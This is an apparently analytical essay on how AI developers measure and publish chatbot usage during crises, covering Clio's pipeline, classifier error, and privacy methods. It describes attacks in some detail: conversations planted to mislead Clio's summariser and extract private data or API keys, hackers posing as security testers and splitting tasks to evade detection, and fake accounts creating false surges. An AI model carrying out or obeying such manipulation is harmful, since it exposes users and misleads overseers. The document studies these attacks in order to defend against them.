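Only one case of misuse in the report, a case of copying, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may be working well, but attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. To choose between these explanations, a reader would need to know how much each model is used and how often investigators check for misuse.

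Sorting cases into standard categories makes them more useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches Anthropic's cases to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. A security chief can compare the resulting list with their company's defences, and if other developers used the same catalogue, their reports could be combined. The analysis drew on a year of investigations and came out in June 2026, so it is better suited to planning next year's defences than to stopping an attack in progress.

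### When the developer cannot see either

In early January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the operation, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. It reached them through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and a platform from the defence software company Palantir.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited a senior administration official who said that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Palantir, and that the Pentagon official Emil Michael worried the software might refuse to work in the middle of a future operation. Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or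 with partners such as Palantir beyond routine technical matters. If Anthropic did ask, the most likely reason is that it had no way to find out for itself.

The dispute soon moved to Anthropic's rules against using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When the company refused to drop them, the Pentagon designated it a risk to the military supply chain. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in the resulting lawsuit, the company told an appeals court that it cannot see its models and has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys them. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation in August, but the appeals court in Washington upheld another, under a different law, by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that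 a heavily restricted model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic was considering an appeal to the full court.

A developer can negotiate for more visibility into how its models are used. OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon is cloud-only, with classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, and that this will let it independently verify that the military respects OpenAI's limits. The arrangement might let OpenAI count some kinds of use, although it would presumably need the government's consent to publish the counts.

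A legislature that wants to know how a military uses Claude would therefore have to ask the military or the contractors that run the platform. Anthropic's crisis report for January 2026 could have included every conversation the company could see and still contained no sign of the raid. The accurate entry for such a network is "not visible", because a reader could easily take a zero or a blank to mean that nothing happened.

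### What even complete logs would miss

Classified networks are an extreme case of a common problem, which is that a developer can see only some of the ways people use AI. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so if someone does part of a task with another company's model, Anthropic can't see that part. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that results from Claude may not hold for other chatbots with different users. Clio also excludes business customers whose agreements provide that Anthropic keeps none of their data.

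Even where logs exist, the account holder may not be the person using the model. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an intruder used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A table of usage by customer would have attributed the attacks to the company that owned the key.

Intent is even harder to measure. In 2025, hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks. A model classifying those conversations by purpose could easily have labelled them legitimate security work. A crisis report can include people's requests and the reasons they gave, but it shouldn't present those reasons as fact.

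Logs also don't show what users did after the conversation. A voter who got the wrong address may have driven there, or may have checked the county website first. An election office could compare the chatbot figures with calls to its helpline and with the number of provisional ballots, which people often cast when they go to the wrong polling place. A surge in all three would be strong evidence that a rumour was doing harm.

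The most serious gap in aggregate monitoring is that it can miss rare, grave acts. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, a minimum threshold also removes small groups from the published figures, so three people planning an attack would not appear. Investigators have to find such cases by other means and report them directly to the authorities, regardless of the published totals.

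No aggregate figure can prove that something did not happen, so a developer that finds no sign of a propaganda network should publish which products, languages and dates it searched, and the smallest network it could have detected.

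## Turning conversations into counts

Before a developer can report that 340 conversations concerned a moved polling place, its software has to identify them. A search for "polling place" would miss a voter who wrote "they switched where we vote", and it would pick up a student's essay on the history of the secret ballot. Language models can instead sort conversations by meaning. Anthropic's Clio is the easiest such system to study, because Tamkin and colleagues published most of its prompts and settings.

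Suppose a man asks a chatbot the day before the election, "My neighbor says we don't vote at Lincoln High anymore, it's the library now. Is that true?" The chatbot tells him to check the county's website. He then asks for help with a cover letter in the same chat.

### One voter's question, step by step

Clio starts with a random sample. Anthropic sometimes picks conversations at random, and sometimes picks Claude's replies at random and takes the conversations they came from. Picking replies favours long conversations. A programmer's session with 80 replies is about forty times as likely to enter the sample as our voter's chat with two. If conversations about elections tend to be short, this makes them look rarer than they are. Crisis monitors should probably sample conversations directly, and their reports should state which method they used.

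Either kind of sample may include too few conversations about a local rumour. If the developer samples one conversation in a hundred, it will get only three or four of the 340. Clio can narrow the data first with a screener, a model that reads each conversation and answers one yes-or-no question. In 2024 Anthropic's election screener checked whether a conversation related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or that year's election, "even if only loosely". Our voter's conversation would pass, but to find enough like it, the developer would have to screen all the traffic it could get from his state.

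Next, a model reads the whole conversation and answers several questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. Tamkin and colleagues asked about the user's overall request, the task, the language, and how concerning the conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5. The model is instructed to keep free-text answers to at most two sentences in English, with no names, locations or other proper nouns. Our voter's request might become "The user asked whether their polling place had moved and wanted help with a cover letter."

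The ban on proper nouns removes "Lincoln High," which protects the voter but also removes the detail the election office most needs. The ban applies only to free-text answers, so a developer could add a multiple-choice facet that lists the county's polling places, including Lincoln High. The count would still have to pass the privacy checks on small groups.

The summary can also be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model may miss sarcasm, misread slang or fail to recognise new developments in the news. The last is a particular problem in a crisis, when people give places, weapons and rumours names that did not exist when the developer trained the model.

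A different model then converts the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so we can picture each conversation as a point in space. A question about whether a voting location has changed will be close to our voter's, and a request to fix Python code will be far away. The facet determines which conversations count as similar. If it described how users phrase their requests, our voter might be near other people who ask short, blunt questions.

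Clio groups the points with an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k centre points. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Every conversation goes into exactly one group, called a cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

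If hundreds of people ask about moved polling places, their conversations may well form their own cluster. If only a dozen do, k-means will probably group them with everyone asking where and when to vote, and the clusters won't show the rumour. Our voter's conversation might not be in either group, since half of its summary is about a cover letter and it could be grouped with job applications. Anthropic raises k for larger samples, sometimes to many thousands, but keeps the exact values secret because they would help attackers work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed a cluster.

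A larger model then compares 50 random summaries from inside the cluster with the 50 closest ones from outside to identify what makes the cluster distinctive. It writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, such as "Verify whether a polling place has changed". Clio drops clusters that are too small or that reveal private information.

Finally, Clio arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy. It groups neighbouring clusters into batches of about forty. Claude then proposes broader titles for each batch, merges duplicates and assigns every cluster to the best-fitting parent. Our voter's cluster might go under "Answer questions about voting procedures", which might go under "Explain government and public services". Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map and colour it by another measure, such as refusal rate, or growth rate, which would highlight a small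 cluster that had doubled since that morning.

All this was already cheap in 2024, when Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for reading and summarising them. The estimate assumes conversations of about 750 words and a single free-text facet. At that rate, ten million conversations would cost just under $5,000. Paying people to write good questions and check the answers is likely to cost much more.

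### How well it worked in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on invented conversations because nobody knows the true mix of topics in real ones. They wrote a list of 20 broad topics and had Claude generate 19,476 chats about them in 15 languages. Clio grouped the chats into clusters and assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop mostly to Claude's tendency to avoid discussing such material, which made it worse at writing and describing the test chats.

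This was an easier test than crisis monitoring, because the researchers gave Clio the list of topics. When Clio generated its own topics, the results were mostly sensible, but it put a large portion of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where someone monitoring a war would have no reason to look.

Anthropic's staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main mistake was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations about several things. They then reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

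These results come from a system built on 2024 models. Current models are much better at understanding text, so a new version would probably make fewer mistakes. Even so, a developer publishing figures about a crisis should report a new test rather than rely on the old one.

Anthropic's use of Clio before the 2024 election was a more realistic trial, since the aim was to find harms that nobody had predicted. Most clusters were harmless, with titles such as "Assist with academic data analysis and research". Others looked suspicious, so staff ran Clio again on a narrower set, read a limited number of conversations and removed some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe no new type of election harm. There may have been none on Claude, or it may have been too rare or too well disguised to form a cluster.

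### How to read a cluster

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) contains the advice on interpreting these clusters that the company wrote for outside researchers in a pilot project. It acknowledges that cluster titles and descriptions are Claude's interpretations of conversations and can be misleading for several reasons.

One problem is a question that forces the model to give an answer. If a facet asks, "What did the chatbot get wrong about voting?", the model will find something wrong in every conversation. Our voter received a reasonable reply, but the model might answer that the chatbot "failed to confirm the location". If thousands of similar answers form a cluster called "Failed to provide polling place information", the report will describe a widespread failure that did not happen. Anthropic recommends adding an option such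 as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to pick out the problem conversations before clustering them. The company removed one facet from the pilot's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading clusters.

Clio also tends to overstate harm. Its prompts slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which makes sense for a safety team that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss an attack. Claude also exaggerates somewhat on its own. Anthropic gives the examples of legal guidance labelled "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer labelled "overconfidence" because it lacked caveats. In an election report, a plain and accurate explanation of a state's voter ID law could get either label. I would want public cluster titles to come from a more neutral prompt than the one Anthropic wrote for its safety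 team.

Cluster sizes are unreliable too. If Anthropic runs the tool twice on the same conversations, it gets different clusters. Questions about moved polling places might form one cluster of 300 in the first run and two clusters of 170 and 130 in the second. A reader who compared Monday's largest cluster with Tuesday's could wrongly conclude that the rumour was fading. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so one title may cover unrelated activities.

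Conversations about several topics cause another error, because each is assigned to only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that they made up roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations as of May 2026. If our voter's conversation is in the job applicants' cluster, a count based on clusters will miss his question about the election. A yes-or-no facet for whether any part of the conversation concerned voting should catch it.

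Anthropic also warns against using the old accuracy figures too broadly. The 3% error rate applies only to clusters based on the topic of a conversation, because nobody tested clusters based on judgements of how Claude behaved or how the user felt.

Evidence from Microsoft suggests that this distinction matters. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a model to label conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, by topic, by the user's intent, and by whether the chatbot completed the user's task. They based their prompts for topic and intent on earlier work in which a model's labels had agreed fairly well with people's. Agreement in that work, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 for topic and 0.57 for intent, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

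Labels for whether a task was complete were much less reliable. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed on only 62% of them, a kappa of 0.25, and the model agreed with one person on 52% and with the other on 39%. The test set had a deliberately unusual mix of labels, and Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that agreement would be 72% and 81% on a typical mix. Even so, many of the conversations that the model marked as incomplete had no real task, such as those in which the user typed only "Hi".

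Measuring the share of wrong answers also means judging the chatbot's behaviour, and only some topics have an official list to check the answers against. For a question such as "Did the chatbot give a fair account of the ceasefire?", a developer should first find out whether people can agree on the answer, because no model can measure it accurately if they can't.

### Fixed categories for trends, clusters for surprises

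To measure how common something is, Anthropic would advise using a categorical classifier, a model that applies the same question and the same list of possible answers to every conversation. Clusters can then help show what each category contains.

A classifier is good for measuring trends because its definition of what to count stays the same. Anthropic put elections and voting at 0.51% of US conversations in late September 2026 and at more than 5% on Election Day. These figures are comparable only if the company counted the same things both times. If it had used clusters, their boundaries would have moved between the two dates.

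A classifier's results can still change if the developer replaces the model behind it. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the newest Claude models, which should make it more accurate but could also cause a sudden jump in a chart. The solution is to run both models on the same sample before switching and publish the difference in their results.

Clusters are better for discovery because nobody has to know what to look for. No list of categories written in September would include a rumour about Lincoln High, but a cluster might reveal it on the afternoon before the vote. Staff could then write a yes-or-no question about the rumour and run it over both that day's conversations and those from the previous Monday, provided the company still had the logs. The report could then compare 340 conversations today with 12 in the same hours last week, even though staff hadn't heard of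 the rumour last week.

OpenAI combines the two methods differently, starting with fixed categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which applied those categories to users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, describes them as deliberately coarse, so that they stay stable across hundreds of millions of conversations. "Seeking Information" covers medical symptoms, celebrity trivia and points of law, and would presumably include our voter's conversation too. To find uses specific to each country, the researchers also formed 500 small clusters and merged them into about 50 topics per country.

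Microsoft's labels are also fixed, with nine intents and thirty subject areas. Our voter's first question would probably count as "information lookup" under "law and politics". That category is closer to what an election office needs, but it still includes questions about divorce and parking fines.

In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) separated work from other uses, summarised and clustered the conversations, and then matched each cluster to a category in an official list of occupations or daily activities. The official list makes the results easy to compare with government surveys of how people spend their time. But because a model classifies whole clusters, any conversation in the wrong cluster also gets the wrong category.

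Iscenko and colleagues tested their method on invented conversations, as Anthropic did, and also compared its labels with labels assigned by people. They shuffled the list of options, a precaution any developer could copy, because models sometimes favour an option for its position.

Google's scheme would probably classify a voting question under government services and civic obligations, along with taxes and permits. None of these schemes was designed for elections, so a developer that wants to support an election office will have to write its own categories. That is not hard, because a dozen questions about registration, mail ballots, polling places, identification and results would cover most of what voters ask.

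### Why rare events are so hard to count

A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time is more than good enough for common topics, but it can be nearly useless for rare ones.

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of other conversations it does not flag. A classifier with 99.9% specificity wrongly flags one in every thousand conversations that are not real cases.

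Of the 250,000 conversations that Anthropic sampled in September 2026, about 5 (0.002%) broke its election rules. A classifier with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 250 of the rest. Anyone who counted every flag as a violation would report a rate of 0.1%, about fifty times too high.

The table applies the same classifier to all four shares Anthropic published, treating each as the true share and assuming 90% sensitivity.

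| True share | Real cases in 250,000 | Real cases flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.75% (politics, broadly) | 14,375 | 12,938 | 236 | 98% |
| 0.51% (elections or voting) | 1,275 | 1,148 | 249 | 82% |
| 0.01% (whom or what to vote for) | 25 | 23 | 250 | 8% |
| 0.002% (breaking election rules) | 5 | 4 or 5 | 250 | 2% |

The number of real cases falls from row to row, but the number of false flags hardly changes, because almost every conversation in the sample is about something else.

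Anthropic's own method must have been much better than this imaginary classifier. Unless the company checked the flags or corrected the total afterwards, a figure of 0.002% means the method wrongly flagged at most about one conversation in 50,000.

The correction is simple algebra, and epidemiologists use it for medical tests under the name of the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Let *p* be the true share of conversations that belong to the category and *q* the share that the classifier flags. The flags consist of real cases that it catches and other conversations that it flags by mistake:

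q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected share:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For elections and voting, the classifier in the table flags 1,397 conversations, so *q* is 0.559%. The top of the fraction is 0.00559 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.00459, and the bottom is 0.9 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.899, which gives a true share of 0.51%. The formula works well here, and the result isn't very sensitive to mistakes. If the specificity were really 99.95% rather than 99.9%, the answer would be 0.57%.

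The same small error in specificity makes the estimate for rule-breaking unreliable. The classifier flags about 0.102% of conversations, and with a specificity of exactly 99.9% the formula returns 0.002%. With 99.95% it returns 0.058%, almost thirty times as much. With 99.89% it returns a negative number, which is impossible for a share. A developer that gets a negative result should conclude that the classifier can't measure anything this rare, rather than round the result up to zero and report no misuse.

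Measuring the specificity more precisely is rarely practical. To be 95% confident that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one conversation in 50,000, someone would have to check about 150,000 conversations that should not be flagged and find no false flags. Even knowing the specificity exactly would not be enough with a sample of 250,000, because the number of false flags varies by chance, typically by about 16 in either direction, which is three times the number of real cases.

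Reading the flagged conversations is much easier. Trained staff could read all of the roughly 255 in a day or two, and Anthropic already lets some employees open conversations to enforce its rules. They would find four or five real cases. Dividing that count by the classifier's sensitivity adjusts for the cases it missed, although sensitivity is hard to measure with so few real examples to test it on. A stronger model could do the reading instead, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

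The formula also breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The classifier then flags real cases and other conversations at the same rate, so its flags contain no information and the denominator is zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in *q* become large errors in *p*.

I think the most dangerous failure in a crisis is a change in the specificity itself. A classifier that looks for people asking whom to vote for will seldom flag a request for Python code by mistake, but it may flag someone comparing two candidates. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of conversations about elections and no others. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, it produces about 13 false flags when 0.51% are about elections, and 125 when 5% are. If it also correctly flagged the same 23 real requests each time, as in the table, the total would rise from 36 to 148. Requests for voting advice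 would seem to have roughly quadrupled as the election approached, even if the real number had not changed.

Correcting the November figures with a specificity measured in September would not remove this false trend. The developer has to draw a new random sample of flags during the crisis, have people check them, and publish each day's count alongside the share of checked flags that were correct.

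## Keeping individuals out of the published figures

An accurate count can still expose someone. Readers can't identify anyone from a report that 340 people in a county asked about a moved polling place, but if they read that one person in a village asked how to avoid conscription, the neighbours may well be able to guess who it was.

For its August 2026 research pilot, Anthropic wrote a privacy threat model, which lists who might attack the published data and what they might want. An attacker could try to link a named person to something that person discussed with Claude, such as a bankruptcy, or infer a fact that isn't in the data, such as an illness. Attackers could also target small, recognisable groups, such as one religious congregation, or companies with unannounced plans.

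National percentages carry little risk of identifying anyone. Anthropic's Election Day figures covered so many people that they revealed nothing about any one of them. The risk grows as figures get more detailed, and an election office needs figures that give the county, the hour and the name of the school.

Developers can protect individuals in five main ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: redaction, minimum thresholds, privacy checks by a model, differential privacy, and processing inside secure hardware.

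### Redaction and minimum thresholds

Redaction means removing names, addresses and other identifying details. Clio redacts by instructing a model to leave these details out of its summaries. Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 5,000 conversations by having a model score each text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, the scores Anthropic considers unacceptable. About 1.5% of the summaries did, and every cluster description scored 4 or 5.

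Quoting users in published summaries exposes personal details. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 invented conversations, clustered the conversations, and searched the published summaries for the strings. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Redaction combined with a minimum threshold of 25 conversations stopped every leak, but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The test favoured the redaction software, which was searching for strings in the same format as the planted ones. Real people also identify themselves in ways that no search pattern will catch, for instance by mentioning their job, their town and a recent post.

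A minimum threshold keeps groups that are too small out of the published figures. It should be based on the number of people, since one worried voter could easily start 25 conversations. Mehta's threshold was based only on conversations, while Clio sets a minimum for both conversations and accounts.

With a threshold of 25, the election office would still see the count of 340 conversations about Lincoln High, but not the count of 12 from the previous Monday. The developer can print "fewer than 25" instead, which is enough to show a surge. People in places where only a dozen voters ever ask would lose out, because their counts would never reach the threshold.

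Readers can sometimes recover a withheld number by subtraction. If a state's published total is 900 conversations and all its counties but one add up to 893, the missing county had seven. Under Anthropic's threat model, this kind of recovery is acceptable unless it leads to one of the harms above. A cautious developer would withhold a second county's number or round the state total.

### A model as the privacy check

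At the end of the Clio process, a model reads each cluster description and rejects any that seems to reveal private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested this checker on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained fictional private details they had inserted. It was right 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the checker catches careless leaks, but little evidence of how it handles deliberate attacks.

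Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*. They mixed invented medical chats into 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and tried to learn each invented patient's disease. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker planted conversations written to mislead Clio's models, then read the published descriptions. In the worst case for privacy, the attack gave a confident answer for 65% of 100 patients, and nearly all of those answers were correct. A model given only the age, gender and symptom was right for 22%.

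The 65% comes from running Clio on Qwen, a family of open-weight models that Anthropic did not write Clio's prompts for. With Claude models, the attack gave a confident answer for 17% of patients and made no mistakes. Larger samples also exposed a smaller share of patients: against an attacker who knew five symptoms, 26% with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's recent studies used about 250,000 each, so the share might be lower still. But a one-in-fifty chance might be enough for someone with a grudge, particularly since the attack gives no answer when it fails, so the attacker knows which answers to trust.

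The privacy checker flagged none of the 163 descriptions that Annamalai and colleagues successfully attacked, and gave more than half of them the top score. Its explanations treated age, gender and common illnesses as too general to identify anyone. A stranger couldn't identify someone from these details, but a colleague who already knows most of them could. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't help.

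Clio's prompts mainly forbid names, places and contact details, not ages and diseases, so Annamalai and colleagues also tried to extract API keys, the secret codes that let software use an account. They recovered 56 out of 100. The invented users in that test had insisted that Claude keep the key exactly as written, which probably made it easier.

The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. The patient's conversation was always in the sample, whereas a developer that samples one conversation in a hundred would leave it out 99 times in 100. Nobody read the descriptions before the attacker saw them, although the researchers also built a version of the attack whose output looks harmless to a human reader.

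### The Imperial College audit

In a test by Anthropic, however, privacy specialists at Imperial College London could not identify any users from the cluster descriptions in its pilot. Anthropic gave them two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to identify users or otherwise violate the threat model. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description contained some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a violation because many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise its minimum thresholds substantially.

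The audit is good evidence that a capable outsider can't identify people from those particular descriptions, which Anthropic's staff had also read before release. It doesn't rule out the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, because the Imperial team received finished data and couldn't plant conversations beforehand.

Higher thresholds would also make local crisis figures less useful. If the minimum rose from 25 people to 500, the report on Lincoln High would not be published.

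### Planted conversations and a public schedule

Anthropic considered planted conversations in its threat model and judged the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. An attacker wouldn't know what question the researchers were asking or which dates they would study, because Anthropic publishes the dates only afterwards. The planted conversations would then have to be picked in random sampling, form a cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

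This argument is reasonable for a single research study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers involved, or people they know, could learn the design in advance, and that malicious actors already send AI models huge numbers of conversations. The objection is simpler for crisis reporting, because the developer would publish most of what the attacker needs to know.

| Obstacle for the attacker | One research study | Daily crisis report |
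|---|---|---|
| Knowing the question | Secret until publication | On a public list |
| Knowing the dates | Announced afterwards | On a public schedule |
| Having the victim in the sample | Unlikely | Almost certain if the developer screens all of a state's traffic |
| Getting past human review | Staff read every description | Staff have a few hours |
| Chances to try | One | One a day |

Crisis reporting can still protect individuals without these obstacles if the scheduled reports contain only fixed categories and counts. *CLIOPATRA* works by getting private details into a model-written description, which a table of counts doesn't include. The developer could publish the counts daily and release cluster descriptions later, covering dates it had not announced, after people had read them. An urgent new rumour would need a description sooner, which a staff member could write by hand.

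Counts are safer, but they can still expose individuals. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, and an attacker could plant accounts to help a group reach that number. If the attacker controlled 99 of a group's 100 accounts, publishing the group's results would expose the only real person in it.

Planted conversations could also create a false surge. Anthropic classes this as a problem of research integrity rather than privacy, but in an election it may be the more likely attack. Someone could plant 340 questions about Lincoln High to make officials spend the day correcting a rumour that nobody had heard. Counting established accounts separately from new ones, or checking the figures against calls to the county's helpline, would make this harder.

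### How much noise a count can bear

With differential privacy, the developer adds a random number to each count before publishing it, so that nobody can tell whether any one person's data were included. This protects a person in a group of 100 even when an attacker controls the other 99.

The formal definition compares two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that differ by one record. A program *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*:

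Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The term δ is a small allowance for failure, and we can set it to zero here. With ε = 1, any published result is then at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely with a voter's data as without them, so a reader learns very little about whether that voter asked. The guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows, and it doesn't rely on a model to recognise private information.

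A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the count. The noise is within three times the scale 95% of the time. With ε = 1, the scale is 1 if each person can add only one conversation to the count, and 20 if each person can add up to 20.

The table applies both scales to the invented Lincoln High figures and to a count of 25. It gives the range that would contain the published number 95% of the time.

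| True count | One conversation per person | Up to 20 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (last Monday) | 9 to 15 | −48 to 72 |
| 25 | 22 to 28 | −35 to 85 |
| 68 (the chatbot confirmed the move) | 65 to 71 | 8 to 128 |
| 340 (today) | 337 to 343 | 280 to 400 |

If each person can contribute only one conversation to the count, the noise hardly matters. If each can contribute up to 20, a true count of 25 has about a one-in-seven chance of coming out at zero or below. The surge to 340 would still be obvious, but the election office couldn't tell whether the chatbot had confirmed the rumour to eight voters or to 128. Facebook added similar noise to a research dataset about shared links, where the noise also affected small counts most.

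The best solution is to count each person at most once per topic. This also suits an election office, which needs to know how many voters are confused rather than how many chats they started. In other uses, a cap this low can bias the result, for example by hiding a few accounts that produce most of the propaganda.

A developer may advertise a small ε that covers only a single conversation. If someone has had 20 relevant conversations, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each amounts to ε = 20 for the person, and the factor of 2.7 becomes about 485 million. This gives the person effectively no protection, so a report should state whether its ε applies to a conversation or to a person.

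Each extra count also reduces privacy. A voter who appears in both the 340 and the 68 has a total privacy loss of ε = 2, and tomorrow's report will add to it.

### What differential privacy does to descriptions

Noise is cheap for large counts in fixed categories, but expensive for written descriptions of topics that nobody chose in advance.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system similar to Clio. The system clusters conversations using a noisy method, and a model then tags a sample of conversations from each cluster, giving each one up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations. Instructions planted in a conversation can therefore have very little influence on the description.

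The researchers tested it on public chatbot conversations, using the topics found by a simplified, non-private Clio as the baseline. Without noise, it found 91% of those topics. It found 72% at the weakest privacy setting and only 8% at the strongest, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The parts of the privacy budget add up to an ε of about 17 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strongest, and even these guarantees apply to a single conversation rather than to a person.

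Models that compared the two systems' summaries preferred the private ones 62–70% of the time. But both systems' summaries scored low when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

Urania has two further drawbacks in a crisis. A list of 200 keywords is unlikely to include Lincoln High. And if noise makes an empty cluster look large enough to publish, the system gives it random keywords and describes a topic that nobody raised. A newsroom might then waste a morning investigating it.

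Even so, weak noise protected individuals better than Clio's model-based checker. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with ε set to 25, between 15% and 51% of their confident answers were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both settings are too loose to offer much of a formal guarantee, so the result at ε = 25 is encouraging but not something to rely on.

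### Secure hardware

All these methods protect users from people who read the report. A user may also want protection from the company that writes it, or proof that the company added the noise it advertised.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that offers both. It runs inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that keep their memory encrypted and let outsiders verify which program is running. A user's device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, releases the key only to those programs. The code is open source and a public log records the approved versions, so outsiders can check without Google's cooperation that the system adds noise to every result.

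Google already uses the system. For example, a small Gemma model sorted transcripts from its Recorder app by topic, and the system released only the noisy totals. Cheu and colleagues don't report a figure for lost accuracy that can be compared with Urania's. The main trade-off is in capping how much each user can contribute, because a low cap biases the totals and a high cap requires proportionally more noise. The system uses part of the data to set the cap at around the 83rd percentile of users' contributions, so that it trims only the heaviest users' contributions.

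An operator might still learn something from the length of the encrypted files or the processing time. Users also have to trust the chip maker not to collude with Google. The guarantee covers each upload separately, so a person who uploads every day gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

A chatbot developer would gain less from this hardware than Google did with Recorder, because the conversations are usually on the developer's servers already. The main benefit for crisis reporting would be proof that the published counts came from the agreed program, with the agreed noise.

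### Why the best misuse signals are hard to publish

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum threshold and the privacy checker, because a propaganda network may consist of five accounts and investigators need to identify them. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a small number of authorised staff can view the results.

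The details that make a finding useful to investigators also make it risky to publish. Anthropic reported the few rule-breaking conversations in its September sample as a national share. If it had broken them down by state or topic, each figure would have described only one or two people, some of whom might be innocent.

Security is another reason to withhold details. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that, in the research pilot, the company shared most clusters that showed misuse but withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the clusters in each study.

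A sensible compromise is to publish, after an investigation, the national totals of networks and accounts removed, and to give the details privately to an election security agency. A confirmed network of five accounts shouldn't have to meet a threshold of 25 people, because the threshold exists to protect ordinary users. But someone should check that the accounts belong together before the public hears about them.

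### Small groups, war and hostile governments

Differential privacy hides individuals, but it isn't designed to hide groups. If 600 people in a besieged town ask how to cross the river at night, adding noise of scale 1 to the published count will conceal whether any particular person asked, but the count will still reveal the plan to the army on the other bank.

Clio's rules protect a village of 100 people, but its privacy scale accepts information that narrows someone's identity to a few thousand people, such as a mention of living in Springfield, Ohio. That standard is sensible for a study of how Americans use chatbots, but in a war, soldiers can search or shell a town of a few thousand people. Naming a language can reveal as much as naming a place if only one minority speaks it.

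Governments that hunt dissidents are also much stronger attackers than the one in Anthropic's threat model, who uses public information and spends a modest amount on computing. A state may have phone records, internet traffic logs and informants. If a report showed that 30 people in one district asked how to get around an internet block between eight and nine in the evening, the police could look up who connected to the chatbot during that hour and go to their homes. The Imperial audit didn't test for this kind of attack.

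Mehta worries that publication could stop people from asking about domestic violence, immigration law or, in hostile jurisdictions, LGBTQ+ identity, and suggests that developers consider not publishing any cluster descriptions on especially sensitive subjects.

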